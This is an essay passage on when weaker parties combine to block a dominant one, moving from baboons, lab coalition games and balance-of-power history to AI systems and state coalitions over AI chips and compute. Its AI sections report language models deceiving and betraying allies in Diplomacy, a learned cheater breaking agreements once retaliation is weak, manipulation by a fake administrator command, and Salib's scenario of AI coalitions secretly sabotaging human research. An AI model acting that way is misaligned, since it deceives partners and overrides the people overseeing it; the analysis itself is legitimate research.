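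The mismatch may be less serious than it looks, because a coalition that could work won't necessarily form. If b is 0.1 or 0.2, two or three males are enough, and they have little reason to recruit more if fighting has any downside.

The best evidence for the model comes from comparing baboon populations. Male coalitions occur in all the East African populations but not in southern Africa, where the top male tends to monopolize the females. The model predicts this pattern, although the southern baboons are a different species and may differ in other ways that matter.

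These observations test strength and, to some extent, contribution, since males join when they stand to gain. They provide little evidence about cohesion, because the top male keeps his rank after losing a fight, so his opponents never have to decide what to do without him. The model also assumes that high-ranking males don't form their own coalition to retaliate. Pandit and van Schaik report that nobody has seen them do so, but a dominant agent with more foresight might well look for allies.

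### How an alliance can grow to include everyone

Leveling coalitions among human hunter-gatherers are larger than those of baboons and reduce differences in rank more. Pandit and van Schaik think their model in which coordination carries no penalty could explain this, perhaps because language makes coordination easier. If so, weapons or shared morality may not be needed as explanations.

Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, simulate the change from small alliances to large ones. In their model, how likely an individual is to help another in a fight depends on its affinity for that individual, not on a calculation of what it would gain from a coalition. Affinities change with experience, so individuals who have won together become more likely to help each other again, but they also fade over time.

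Alliances in this model often appear suddenly instead of growing steadily. They are more likely when the group is large, when individuals notice one another's fights and can persuade others to help, and when affinities fade slowly. If the young also inherit their elders' social ties, a single alliance of the whole group can form within several generations and share resources evenly. After that, no individual can dominate the group, because everyone else would side against it.

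*The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* reports a similar sudden shift to equality in a different model. It also points out that the earlier model assigns affinities at random and doesn't connect them to language or the other changes that might have made early humans more equal than apes.

A simulation can show only that a process is possible. This one is mainly about cohesion, and it suggests that allies may stay together out of habit even when they would leave if they calculated carefully. The habit takes many fights to develop, so a coalition with one chance to stop a leader would need to have built its loyalty in earlier, less important disputes.

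### Three players with unequal strength

In experiments with people, researchers can set each participant's strength exactly. In 1956, the sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory of which two members of a group of three will combine. He assumed that people want to control as many others as possible. In 1961, William Gamson proposed instead that people expect a share of the prize in proportion to the resources they bring.

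Suppose three players have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, so that any two can beat the third. In Caplow's theory, the middle player wants to join the weakest, whom it can control, and avoid the strongest, who would control it. The strongest is happy with either partner, since it would control both others either way. The weakest has no preference, because either partner would control it. The strongest and middle players therefore don't join each other, but either may join the weakest.

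Gamson's theory predicts a single coalition, between the two weaker players. The weakest player expects 2/5 of the prize with the middle player but only 2/6 with the strongest. The middle player expects 3/5 with the weakest but only 3/7 with the strongest, so these two prefer each other. Riker's size principle uses the same reasoning.

The theory of simple games, by contrast, gives all three players equal power, so all three pairs should be equally likely.

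W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested Caplow's predictions in 1957. They had 30 groups of three male students race counters around a board. On every throw of a die, each player moved forward by the number thrown multiplied by his strength, so the strongest player always won unless others combined against him. Two players could form an alliance at any time by agreeing on how to divide the prize, after which they moved as one with their combined strength. Each group played three games with each set of strengths, for a total of 90 games per set.

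| Strengths | The two weaker players combined | The strongest combined with another | No coalition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 2, 2 | 64 | 25 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 59 | 29 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 7 | 21 | 62 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 8 | 22 | 60 |

When the players had strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players combined in about two thirds of the games. The strongest player joined the weakest in 20 games and the middle player in 9. Caplow was therefore right that the strongest and middle players would seldom combine. But the weakest player joined the middle one about three times as often as it joined the strongest, which fits Gamson's theory better. Gamson's theory can't explain why the strongest player was in the winning coalition in nearly a third of the games.

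The last two rows test how well people judge strength. When the players' strengths are 3, 1, 1 or 4, 2, 1, the strongest player wins whatever the others do, so no coalition makes sense. The players still formed one in about a third of these games. In 15 of the 180 games, the two weaker players combined although they were bound to lose, and in 43 the strongest player shared a prize they could have kept for themselves.

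Other experiments with three unequal players gave different results. A Michigan State University thesis by Kline found two conflicting patterns. In some studies the two weak players united and divided the prize in proportion to their resources, while in others all three pairs formed equally often and split the prize equally. Kline argued that features of the experiments unrelated to the theories could have produced these results. For example, holding the largest number may have given a player higher status.

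Harold Kelley and John Arrowood had raised a related objection in 1960. They suspected that Vinacke and Arkoff's players hadn't noticed that all three had equal bargaining power. When Kelley and Arrowood simplified the game and let groups play it repeatedly, the two weaker players combined less often as they gained experience. If this explanation is right, people start out combining against the player who looks strongest, and do so less once they realize that player's strength gives no advantage. This is mildly encouraging for a blocking coalition, because its members would face an agent with a real advantage.

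In these games strength is fixed, players give up nothing by contributing, and partners can't break an agreement once they have made it. The experiments therefore test only whether weaker players would rather join each other than the leader, which is the first step in cohesion. The middle player never has to worry that the weakest will desert, and the weakest never has to worry that the middle player will turn on it after the race.

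### Bargaining in apex games

The weaker players have a harder task in apex games, where the strongest player needs only one partner and the others can stop it only if they all unite. In the five-player version with votes of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the terms of a deal depend in theory on how the players bargain.

In Montero's model, one player at a time proposes a division of the prize and the others vote on it. A strong player who proposes can offer a weak partner 1/7 and keep 6/7. A weak player who proposes keeps 4/7 and gives either 3/7 to the strong player or 1/7 to each of the other three weak players. If the players instead take turns demanding a share, and a coalition forms as soon as players with enough votes have made compatible demands, theory predicts shares in proportion to votes. The strong player then gets 3/4 and its one partner 1/4, or four weak players unite and get 1/4 each, so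 it no longer matters much who goes first.

Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, compared the two procedures in the laboratory, using groups of five with either equal votes or an apex player. Behavior differed less between the procedures than the theories predict. Changes between situations went in the direction both theories predict, but the exact shares did not follow either procedure as closely as the theories predict.

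This makes the choice of bargaining procedure less important for a group of weak agents than theory suggests. It also makes Montero's precise predictions of how often the weak players unite less reliable, since they depend on players making and accepting exactly the predicted offers. The experiment concerns cohesion, meaning what it takes to attract and keep a partner. But the players were dividing money, and unlike in the experiment by Ke and colleagues, joining the strong player put them in no danger later.

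### European powers since 1495

Wars between great powers match the problem better, because a state that helps the leader may be its next victim, but the evidence from them is much messier. In a 2005 study of Europe from 1495 to 1999, Jack Levy and William Thompson systematically tested whether other great powers formed alliances against the strongest one, which political scientists call balancing.

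According to Fiammenghi's summary of the main result in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), the great powers tended to balance against a continental power once it had about a third of the system's military resources. Being the strongest was not enough alone to make them balance. Fiammenghi treats one third as a first approximation for Europe's continental powers, not as a law.

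It may make sense to act when the leader has about a third of all power, because blocking it takes more rivals as its share grows. Suppose the leader faces five equally strong rivals. If it has a third of all power, each rival has about 13 percent, and any three can outweigh it while the other two stay neutral. If the leader has 40 percent, it takes four. At 45 percent, each rival has 11 percent and it takes all five. States that wait that long may still have enough combined power to stop the leader, but it can break their coalition by winning over any one of them.

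Fiammenghi also puts the point at which balancing becomes futile at about 45 percent, for a more general reason. In theory a leader needs half of all power to be safe, but alliances have drawbacks, so the practical limit is lower. Between a third and 45 percent, a state that gains power becomes less secure because its allies desert and neutral states turn against it. Beyond 45 percent it becomes more secure again, because the others give up balancing and accommodate it. The example with five rivals depends on the rivals being equal. If one were much stronger than the rest, fewer would be needed to block the leader.

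Counting the states on each side can be misleading. Many states sided with Napoleon out of fear or hope of gaining territory, and in 1809 Austria fought France almost alone. Fiammenghi argues that this mattered less than it seems, because small states such as Denmark and Saxony had little effect on France's security, while Austria, Britain and Russia could threaten it. This argument fits the rule for finding the smallest coalition, which adds the heaviest agents first.

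Levy and Thompson mostly test contribution, because they look at whether states joined an alliance at all. An alliance can form and still be too weak or too divided to win. Five coalitions failed to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France between 1792 and 1809, and the sixth succeeded only in 1814. Prussia stayed out in 1805, when Austria and Russia were fighting France, and went to war in 1806, after Austria had made peace. France's opponents therefore fought it partly one at a time, which is the worst way to fight a stronger enemy under Lanchester's square law.

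### Why sea powers provoke less resistance

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compared Europe with the global maritime system over the last five centuries and found that states balanced much less often against the leading sea power than against the leading power in Europe. When the leading sea power had a larger share of naval strength, coalitions against it were fewer and smaller. Alliances with it were larger and more common, and outnumbered those against it.

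Levy and Thompson argue that other states fear sea powers less than land powers because sea powers are more interested in access to markets than in conquering other great powers. A strong continental army alarms its neighbors even when it isn't used, while a strong navy alarms other states mainly when it is used against them.

Fiammenghi objects that some of the leading sea powers in the data, such as Portugal and the Netherlands, were never close to dominating anyone. It would have been strange for other states to unite against them, so the lack of coalitions is little evidence for or against balance-of-power theory. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it does little to weaken Levy and Thompson's explanation, because both sides agree that states had little reason to fear these countries. They disagree about whether such cases are exceptions to the theory or fall outside it.

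The United States after the Cold War is harder to interpret because two explanations fit the absence of a coalition against it. Levy and Thompson's theory implies that other states didn't balance against it because, as a sea power, it didn't threaten them enough. Fiammenghi thinks it had become too strong for balancing to work. These explanations would call for different remedies, since the first concerns other states' willingness to contribute to a coalition and the second concerns the leader's strength. A leader that others don't fear could still face a coalition if it started to behave badly, but one that is already too strong could do as it liked.

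Fiammenghi also offers an explanation for why nobody stopped the United States while it was still rising. For decades the Soviet Union roughly balanced it alone. When the Soviet Union unexpectedly collapsed, the United States became dominant without having to defeat a coalition. A block that depends on one strong member can end when that member collapses, even if nobody betrays it.

### Systems in which one state won

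Europe may be a poor guide to how such contests usually end. Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain European history, so testing it on the same history can't show that it holds elsewhere. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, therefore collected eight case studies from outside modern Europe, including ancient China, India, Greece and the Middle East, the rise of Rome, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They conclude that this evidence contradicts much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power. In a companion article the same year, Wohlforth and colleagues report that the cases are inconsistent with any theory in which international systems tend toward balance.

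Ancient China is the clearest example of a block that failed. In the third century BCE, the state of Qin faced six major rivals, which repeatedly tried to form alliances against it. Qin made separate deals with some of them while it attacked others, and between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered all six, one after another. Qi stayed out of the fighting until it was the only rival left, then surrendered. According to the historian Sima Qian, Qin had bribed Qi's chief minister. The rivals' failure to contribute and stay together mattered at least as much as any lack of strength, and Qin used much the same methods as the dominant agents in the previous section's models.

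Assyria's opponents did better for a while. In 853 BCE, a coalition of about a dozen kings, led by Damascus, fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria. Assyria claimed a victory but did not advance much further, and the coalition resisted several more campaigns over the next eight years. By 841 it had broken up. Damascus then fought alone, while Israel, a former ally, paid tribute to Assyria. The coalition was strong enough to stop Assyria in battle, but it had to stay together for as long as Assyria remained a threat, and Assyria lasted more than two centuries longer.

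The outcome in histories like these depends on strength, contribution and cohesion all at once, which makes it more relevant than a count of alliances but harder to explain. A leader may win because its rivals quarreled, because it governed conquered land unusually well, or because it was too strong from the start. News also traveled slowly in these societies, and rulers had only a rough idea of one another's strength, so coalitions may have formed later than they would have with better information.

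The results also depend on the period studied. If a study ends when one conqueror takes over a system that had been balanced for centuries, the system counts as a failure, even though its history includes many successful blocks. Qin's empire collapsed within about 15 years of its victory. But if a threshold is irreversible, a single failure makes dominance permanent, however many earlier attempts were blocked.

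In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books, Nexon concludes that a "weak" version of balance-of-power theory might be worth saving. Nexon's summary of the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), says the stronger versions cannot survive the evidence and arguments in those books. The weak version holds that states have reasons to resist a rising power, but it doesn't predict that a balance will result. On this reading, a dominant agent should expect opposition, but that opposition may not be enough to block it.

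## Whether AI systems would combine against a leader

AI systems might be better than states at forming a blocking coalition. They could negotiate in seconds, and some might be able to make promises their partners can check. But a dominant AI might improve too fast for its rivals to organize, and AI systems good at forming coalitions could form them against people.

### A close race

The main reason to expect AI systems to combine against a leader is that several developers may build powerful AI at around the same time. The first system might be able to beat any one rival but not several at once. If the rivals can see that its lead will keep growing, they have good reason to join forces early.

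Something like this happens in strategy games such as Civilization. More land brings more cities, which bring more science and soldiers, which bring more land. Against the game's own computer players, a leading player can usually keep growing until nobody can stop them. Human opponents anticipate this and ally against the leader, and long games often settle into two alliances of nearly equal strength. This is an impression from playing, and it may not carry over to AI systems. People playing these games mostly want to win, while an AI system with some other goal might accept a share of the leader's gains instead of joining a coalition against it.

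The rivals' chances depend on how much the leader improves during its head start. Suppose all the systems double in capability at the same rate and the leader is three months ahead. If doubling takes three months, the leader is always twice as capable as each rival, so three rivals can outweigh it, provided their capabilities add up. If doubling takes two weeks, the leader is about 90 times as capable as each rival, so it takes 91 rivals to outweigh it. Training a new model typically takes months, which favors the rivals, but an AI that could improve itself without retraining might go through many more rounds of improvement in the same time.

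A leader could also strike before a coalition formed, for example by breaking into its rivals' computers and sabotaging their training runs. The attack might fail, since the rivals would have nearly equal AI systems to defend them. If improvement eventually slowed for everyone, the leader and its opponents could then coexist for a long time. In Langley's model, by contrast, someone always crosses the threshold.

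### Agreeing not to improve

AI systems could also agree that none of them will build a more capable successor. The legal scholar Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that they would have good reason to. An AI that builds such a successor faces the same danger as people who build powerful AI, because the successor may have different goals and more power to pursue them. Giving the successor exactly the same goal doesn't always help. If an AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, a stronger copy with the same rule will compete with it for steel.

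Salib expects AI systems to understand this danger before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they know how to make the result safe. Such systems would prefer to wait. (Salib uses words like "fear" only as shorthand for how goal-directed systems would behave.)

AI systems might race to improve themselves anyway, each because it expected another to. Salib thinks they may handle this problem better than people do, because they might show one another their code, identical copies could predict each other's choices, and only a few systems would be able to improve themselves at first. Salib also suggests that the situation may be a stag hunt, in which each player is glad to cooperate if it is sure the others will. That is easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating whatever the others do.

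Showing code helps only if the other systems can understand it, which Salib admits may be hard. A system could also show its partners one program and run another. The number of capable systems matters because a single system that breaks the agreement may cross the threshold alone, and that number won't stay small if people keep building them. Unless the others can stop that system, the minimum blocking coalition includes every system able to improve itself. If each has a 95 percent chance of keeping the agreement, independently of the others, the agreement holds 86 percent of the time with three systems, 70 percent with seven and only 8 percent with fifty.

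Recent experiments partly support the point about copies. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether copies of one language model can coordinate without communicating when each knows that the others are copies. In most kinds of two-player game, several models did better than the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. But open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worse than the Nash equilibrium when the players had to choose different actions or preferred different outcomes. In team games, most models fell below the Nash level once each player had three actions. Copies therefore seem best at all doing the same thing, such as refraining from improvement. They would probably find it harder to decide which three of five members should bear the burden of a block.

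Salib also predicted that AI progress would pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". So far, AI systems have helped to speed up progress, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. This is only weak evidence against Salib's theory, because the theory is about systems that act on their own goals, while these models do this work on their developers' instructions.

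### Contracts and who gets left out

Many coalitions depend on promises that members can trust. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* that simple learning programs do badly without such promises. In one of their games, three players each choose one of two actions. If one player chooses differently from the other two, it gets nothing and they get half the prize each. If all three choose the same action, each gets a third.

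If one player always repeats the same action, the other two could shut it out by both switching to the other action. But a player who switches alone gets nothing, while one who doesn't switch always gets at least a third. The programs, which learned by trial and error, ended up copying the player that repeated its action.

In a second game, each player starts with five chips and on every turn must give one to another player or throw it away. The player with the most chips at the end wins, and players who tie share the prize. Two players who exchange chips can beat the third, but each would do better by accepting a chip and giving nothing back. The programs soon stopped giving each other chips, and all three tied.

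Hughes and colleagues then let players offer each other contracts, which the game enforced if both offered the same one. Two programs that could sign contracts learned to trade with each other and shut out a third that couldn't. When all three could sign, they competed to be in the winning pair. In a later version, the game penalized players for breaking a contract instead of enforcing it. Alliances still formed, but the programs learned that signing could benefit them only after the experimenters pushed them into signing contracts during training.

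The programs started with no language and no knowledge of bargaining, so their failure to form alliances is poor evidence about today's models. The effect of contracts is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the payoffs. The excluded player was no stronger than the others and had threatened nobody. It lost because it couldn't make a binding promise. People could be excluded for the same reason if AI systems can check one another's code but have no similar way to check people's intentions.

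Salib describes a coalition of AI systems that have agreed not to improve themselves and might also try to stop people from improving AI, by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. They would have a further motive, since people tend to stop running old models once better ones exist. Salib sees a benefit in this sabotage, because it might keep people from building a superintelligence that destroys them. But AI systems able to do this in secret could overrule people on other matters too.

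Cooperation among AI systems can hurt outsiders without any sabotage. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language models tended to cooperate in a game where competing firms decide how much to produce. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they compete, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. If they cooperate, each sells 3 units at a price of 6 and earns 18. The buyers, who aren't players in the game, pay 50 percent more per unit. A model's willingness to cooperate with other models is therefore no evidence that it would treat people well.

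### Stopping a leader in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to a test of blocking. In *AI Diplomacy*, a project of the online publication Every, language models play seven European powers that negotiate and then move armies and fleets. The map has 34 supply centers and the first player to own 18 wins, so the others can block a leader as long as they hold 17 between them.

Suppose a leader has 15 centers and its four opponents have 7, 6, 4 and 2. The three largest opponents hold exactly 17, so they can block the leader even if it takes everything else. All three are needed, because no other three opponents hold enough centers. They don't need a larger army than the leader, because an attack succeeds only if it is stronger than the defense at the place attacked. But if any of them loses a center to the leader, they need the fourth opponent's help.

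In one of Every's 2025 games, OpenAI's model o3 organized a coalition to stop Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when Germany looked likely to win. According to Every (2025), o3 also secretly protected Germany from elimination, then changed course and won the game itself. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) describes what is probably the same game. In that account, Anthropic's Claude began as Gemini's ally, but o3 won Claude over with the prospect of a four-way draw, then betrayed and eliminated it.

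The coalition was strong enough to stop Germany but did not hold together, and its organizer became the new dominant agent. Keeping Germany alive may have helped o3, because the other players had less reason to watch o3 while Germany still looked dangerous.

One game can show that a language model can organize a block and exploit it, but not how often this happens, especially since Every picked the game as a highlight. Firstpost reports 15 games, while Every mentions dozens. Even if a model did this in exactly one of 15 games, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 32 percent.

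Alexander Duffy, who built Every's game, later worked on a more systematic study, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026). It had various models play France in 20 games each against six copies of a small model. After each round of negotiation, players rated their relationships with one another on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. As a player gained supply centers, its relationships with the others got much worse, unless the player was Claude Opus 4.

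We would expect this if the models resist a leader, but a simpler explanation is that players often gain centers by taking them from others, who may resent the attack even if the attacker is nowhere near winning. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving one player extra centers at the start and seeing whether the others cooperate more against it. Players may also rate another player badly without forming an alliance against it.

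Good relationships may hold a strong player back. o3 stayed on good terms with the others even when it had a large army. When Duffy and colleagues removed negotiation, o3 scored 3.1 points higher than Kimi-K2, another strong model, on a measure that combines survival, territory and early victory. With negotiation, it led by only 0.65. The researchers suggest that o3 had been reluctant to take territory from its allies. With 20 games per model, the evidence is suggestive at best.

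A dominant agent can also try to talk other players out of a coalition against it. In another experiment, all the other players considered Turkey an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to change their minds. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy seldom worked. Lies moved players away from "enemy" 11 percent of the time, and a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey did so 31 percent of the time. If three pivotal coalition members responded independently, a leader that tried the fake command on all of them would have a 67 percent chance of moving at least one away from "enemy". But all the targets were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small. Identical copies might all fall for the same trick, so a coalition of them could collapse at once.

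Direct evidence about newer models is scarce. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied language models in two-player games and largely neglected how they form coalitions. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) found that cooperation among models sharing a resource was fragile when some had more power than others. But the players couldn't communicate, punish one another or form coalitions, so the experiment can't show whether the weaker ones would have united.

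### Whether AI agents keep their promises

Duffy and colleagues also checked how often four models broke their promises to other players.

| Promise | Share broken, lowest to highest of the four models |
| --- | --- |
| Not to interfere | 10–30% |
| Not to attack | 19–49% |
| To attack together | 60–78% |
| To support another player's units | 66–76% |

The models kept promises not to interfere much more often than promises to help, which favors blocks that work by denial. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most reliable of the four, three independent promises not to interfere would all hold 72 percent of the time, while three promises of support would all hold only 4 percent of the time. Some of the difference may reflect incompetence, because a player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, while support takes a correct order. Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a broken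 promise, and they had another AI model judge only eight games for each player.

Later models kept most of their agreements in a different game. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four players fought over 12 territories and made private, unenforced deals. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 78 percent of its agreements, a mix of six models kept 70 percent, and human players kept 65 percent. But Gemini also sent a deceptive message in 31 percent of its negotiations.

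In this game, an agent's win rate rose from 22 to 33 percent when O'Neill and colleagues told it to deceive others where necessary. But the game is a poor test of blocking. Each player has a secret objective and sees only part of the map, so the others may not know who is about to win.

Punishment can make AI agents far more honest, as Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022). They gave Diplomacy programs that didn't use ordinary language a simple way to agree on their next moves. With binding agreements, these programs won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that couldn't communicate. When agreements weren't binding, programs that broke them whenever it looked useful won two or three times as often as those that kept them.

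The researchers then created programs that punished a cheater for the rest of the game by trying to lower its chance of winning as well as raise their own. When these programs were in the majority, they won more often than constant cheaters.

A more careful cheater still had a slight advantage. Kramár and colleagues let a program learn when to break its agreements in games against six punishers. It learned to wait until it had a lot to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate effectively. It kept 99.7 to 99.8 percent of its agreements and won only 1 to 2 percent more often than the punishers. But it won 53 percent of the few games in which it cheated, where it broke its agreements on average more than 80 percent of the way through.

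A nearly perfect record is therefore weak evidence that an AI will keep its word near the threshold. The cheater's partners would have seen it act honestly almost every time until it had little left to fear from them. A blocking coalition would learn more by tracking whether its members can still punish their strongest partner than by counting the promises that partner has kept.

Punishment is also hard to sustain, because it hurts the punisher's own chances. Kramár and colleagues found that a group of punishers is close to a stable equilibrium but not quite in one. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents could strengthen cooperation, though that wouldn't deter an AI about to cross the threshold.

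## Proposals for a coalition of states against a leading AI power

AI systems run on chips and electricity, so for now a government can stop one by cutting off its supplies. Several groups have therefore proposed coalitions of states to hold back whichever country or company leads in AI. Their proposals include an embargo, a joint AI project, a campaign of sabotage and a worldwide halt.

### A treaty that starts at 20 percent

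*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* forecasts that middle powers, meaning states weaker than the United States and China, have little chance of winning the AI race and can do little alone to stop it. As in Langley's model, the leader pulls further ahead once AI can do most AI research, until it has a decisive strategic advantage. Before that, the superpowers might lose control of their AI or go to war.

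The same researchers have drafted an agreement under which middle powers would together try to prevent anyone, including a superpower, from building superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. A country that pursued dangerous research without accepting verification would face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.

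In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defense, because the agreement would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. The agreement would specify in advance which research triggers which penalty. All members would act at the same time to share any retaliation.

The agreement takes effect once its signatories account for at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. This threshold is meant to be large enough to put real pressure on a superpower without requiring one to join. Before the agreement takes effect, a country can sign without antagonizing anyone or giving up much, which reassures it much as a refund reassures players in a threshold game.

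The population requirement is the harder one for rich countries. On rough figures for 2025, the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea have about 30 percent of world GDP but only 9 percent of the world's people, so they couldn't bring the agreement into force by themselves. The EU and India could, with about 21 percent of GDP and 23 percent of the population. Without India, the EU would fall slightly short of the population requirement even if Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh all signed.

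A 20 percent share of the world economy does not show that a coalition could block a superpower. The researchers expect the coalition to grow, since membership becomes more attractive as more countries restrict trade with outsiders, but this growth may not start at 20 percent. Suppose the coalition isolates both superpowers and any country that still trades with them, and each country's trade with others is proportional to their GDP. A country that stays out loses its trade with the coalition's 20 percent of the world economy. If it joins, it loses its trade with the superpowers, which have about 43 percent. Considering trade alone, a country loses less by joining only once the coalition has more than 43 percent of world GDP, or about three quarters of GDP outside the United States and China. If the United States were the only target, the threshold would be about 26 percent of world GDP.

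Fear of superintelligence could persuade countries to join the coalition earlier. But the researchers concede that even completely isolating a superpower may fail once it believes superintelligence is within reach, because it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory.

The trade rules help encourage states to contribute by reserving some benefits for members, much as the Montreal Protocol did. The right of self-defense encourages contribution less, because it lets members attack without obliging any of them to go first, and each would rather another member took the risk.

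### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power can instead side with one superpower and hope that it wins. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* calls this strategy the Vassal's Wager. The patron must develop superintelligence first, keep it under control and avoid an extremely destructive war. If the chances of these were 60, 80 and 80 percent, the chance of all three would be about 38 percent. Even if all three happened, the patron could ignore the middle power's sovereignty, and the middle power would have no recourse.

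Those odds are poor, but a government has to compare them with the coalition's odds, which its own membership may barely affect. A state that makes this wager and takes its resources to the other side both weakens the coalition and strengthens the leader. If a coalition has 55 units of power against a leader's 45 and a member with 6 changes sides, the leader is ahead by 51 to 49.

Chatham House thinks aligning with a superpower can be the most rational option for a state that has acute security threats, limited technical capacity or strong existing ties to the superpower. The state gets advanced technology without the full burden of developing it, but has few options if the superpower's priorities change. Taiwan and South Korea face acute threats and rely on American protection. They also have some of the factories that a blocking coalition would most want to control.

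### Could everyone else outweigh the United States?

A coalition's strength depends heavily on which resource one counts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including chips China makes itself. The other rows of the table are rough figures for 2025.

| Resource | United States | China | Everyone else |
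| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| GDP | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% |

A moderately large group of countries could outweigh the United States in GDP but not in computing power, since all other countries combined, including China, have 28 percent of the world's computing power. They would need more than two and a half times as much as they have now to match the United States.

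The gap also seems to be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States took 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026. If the world total tripled and the United States kept taking 78 percent of the additions, its share would rise from 72 to 76 percent. The article puts China's share at about 18 percent by number of chips, but many of those chips are less powerful, so counting chips would overstate the strength of a coalition with China.

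Older figures give China a larger share of computing capacity. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the shares at about 75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the EU. These figures come from data on large computing clusters, which covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The American share is nearly the same in the older and newer estimates, so the conclusion that nobody can outweigh the United States is fairly secure.

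A state also doesn't necessarily control the computing power located in it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 percent. Some of the computing power that the table counts under "everyone else" therefore belongs to American companies, which might not let a foreign coalition use it.

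If the dominant agent is a company, though, it may be much easier to block. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic gets its computing power mainly from Google and Amazon. If those were its only suppliers, the two could block it by refusing to rent to it. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that Anthropic also pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for a computing cluster, which would raise the size of the coalition needed to three. These suppliers profit from Anthropic, so they have little reason to block it.

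A state is often the smallest coalition that can block a company on its territory. According to Leicht, the US government used export controls in 2026 to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model. Other countries then have to worry about the state that holds this power.

### Chips and the machines that make them

A coalition needs far fewer members to deny the leading power an essential input than to outweigh it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. Because the leader depends on both companies, Taiwan or the Netherlands could in theory block it alone.

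An embargo would leave the leader with the chips it already has, but these would soon be a small share of what it would otherwise own. Stanford HAI estimates that world AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If American capacity would otherwise grow at that rate and Taiwan cut off all new chips, the United States would have about 30 percent of its expected capacity after one year and 9 percent after two. A Dutch embargo on EUV machines would act more slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the ones they have.

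The coalition would also have to decide who still gets chips. If Taiwan stopped production altogether, each country's share of chips would freeze with the United States far ahead. To catch up, the coalition would have to keep the factories running and take the chips itself, which the United States would probably resist much harder.

Embargoes are also temporary. According to the analysis that described the Vassal's Wager, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI program, but the superpowers would probably develop domestic supply chains within a handful of years. The delay would be useful if the coalition used the time for something else, such as negotiating a verified halt.

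A government also doesn't necessarily control a company on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and compare where companies have their headquarters with where production takes place. Swiss companies hold positions in nine elements, but Switzerland hosts production for only one. Vietnamese companies hold a position in one element, while Vietnam hosts production for four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither headquarters nor production alone gives a government control.

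So far the leader has made better use of these inputs than its potential opponents. According to guywj's *The Long Peace That Isn't*, Washington has pressed the Dutch government since 2019 to restrict ASML's exports to China. The result is a working denial coalition against the runner-up rather than the leader. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

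Even this coalition has not stopped chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million chips. An embargo on the United States would have to stop similar smuggling without the help of American officials, who now enforce many of the controls.

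A broad disruption of chip supplies would also hurt the leader less than its main rival. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A middle-power coalition that restricted supplies to both superpowers equally could therefore increase the American lead.

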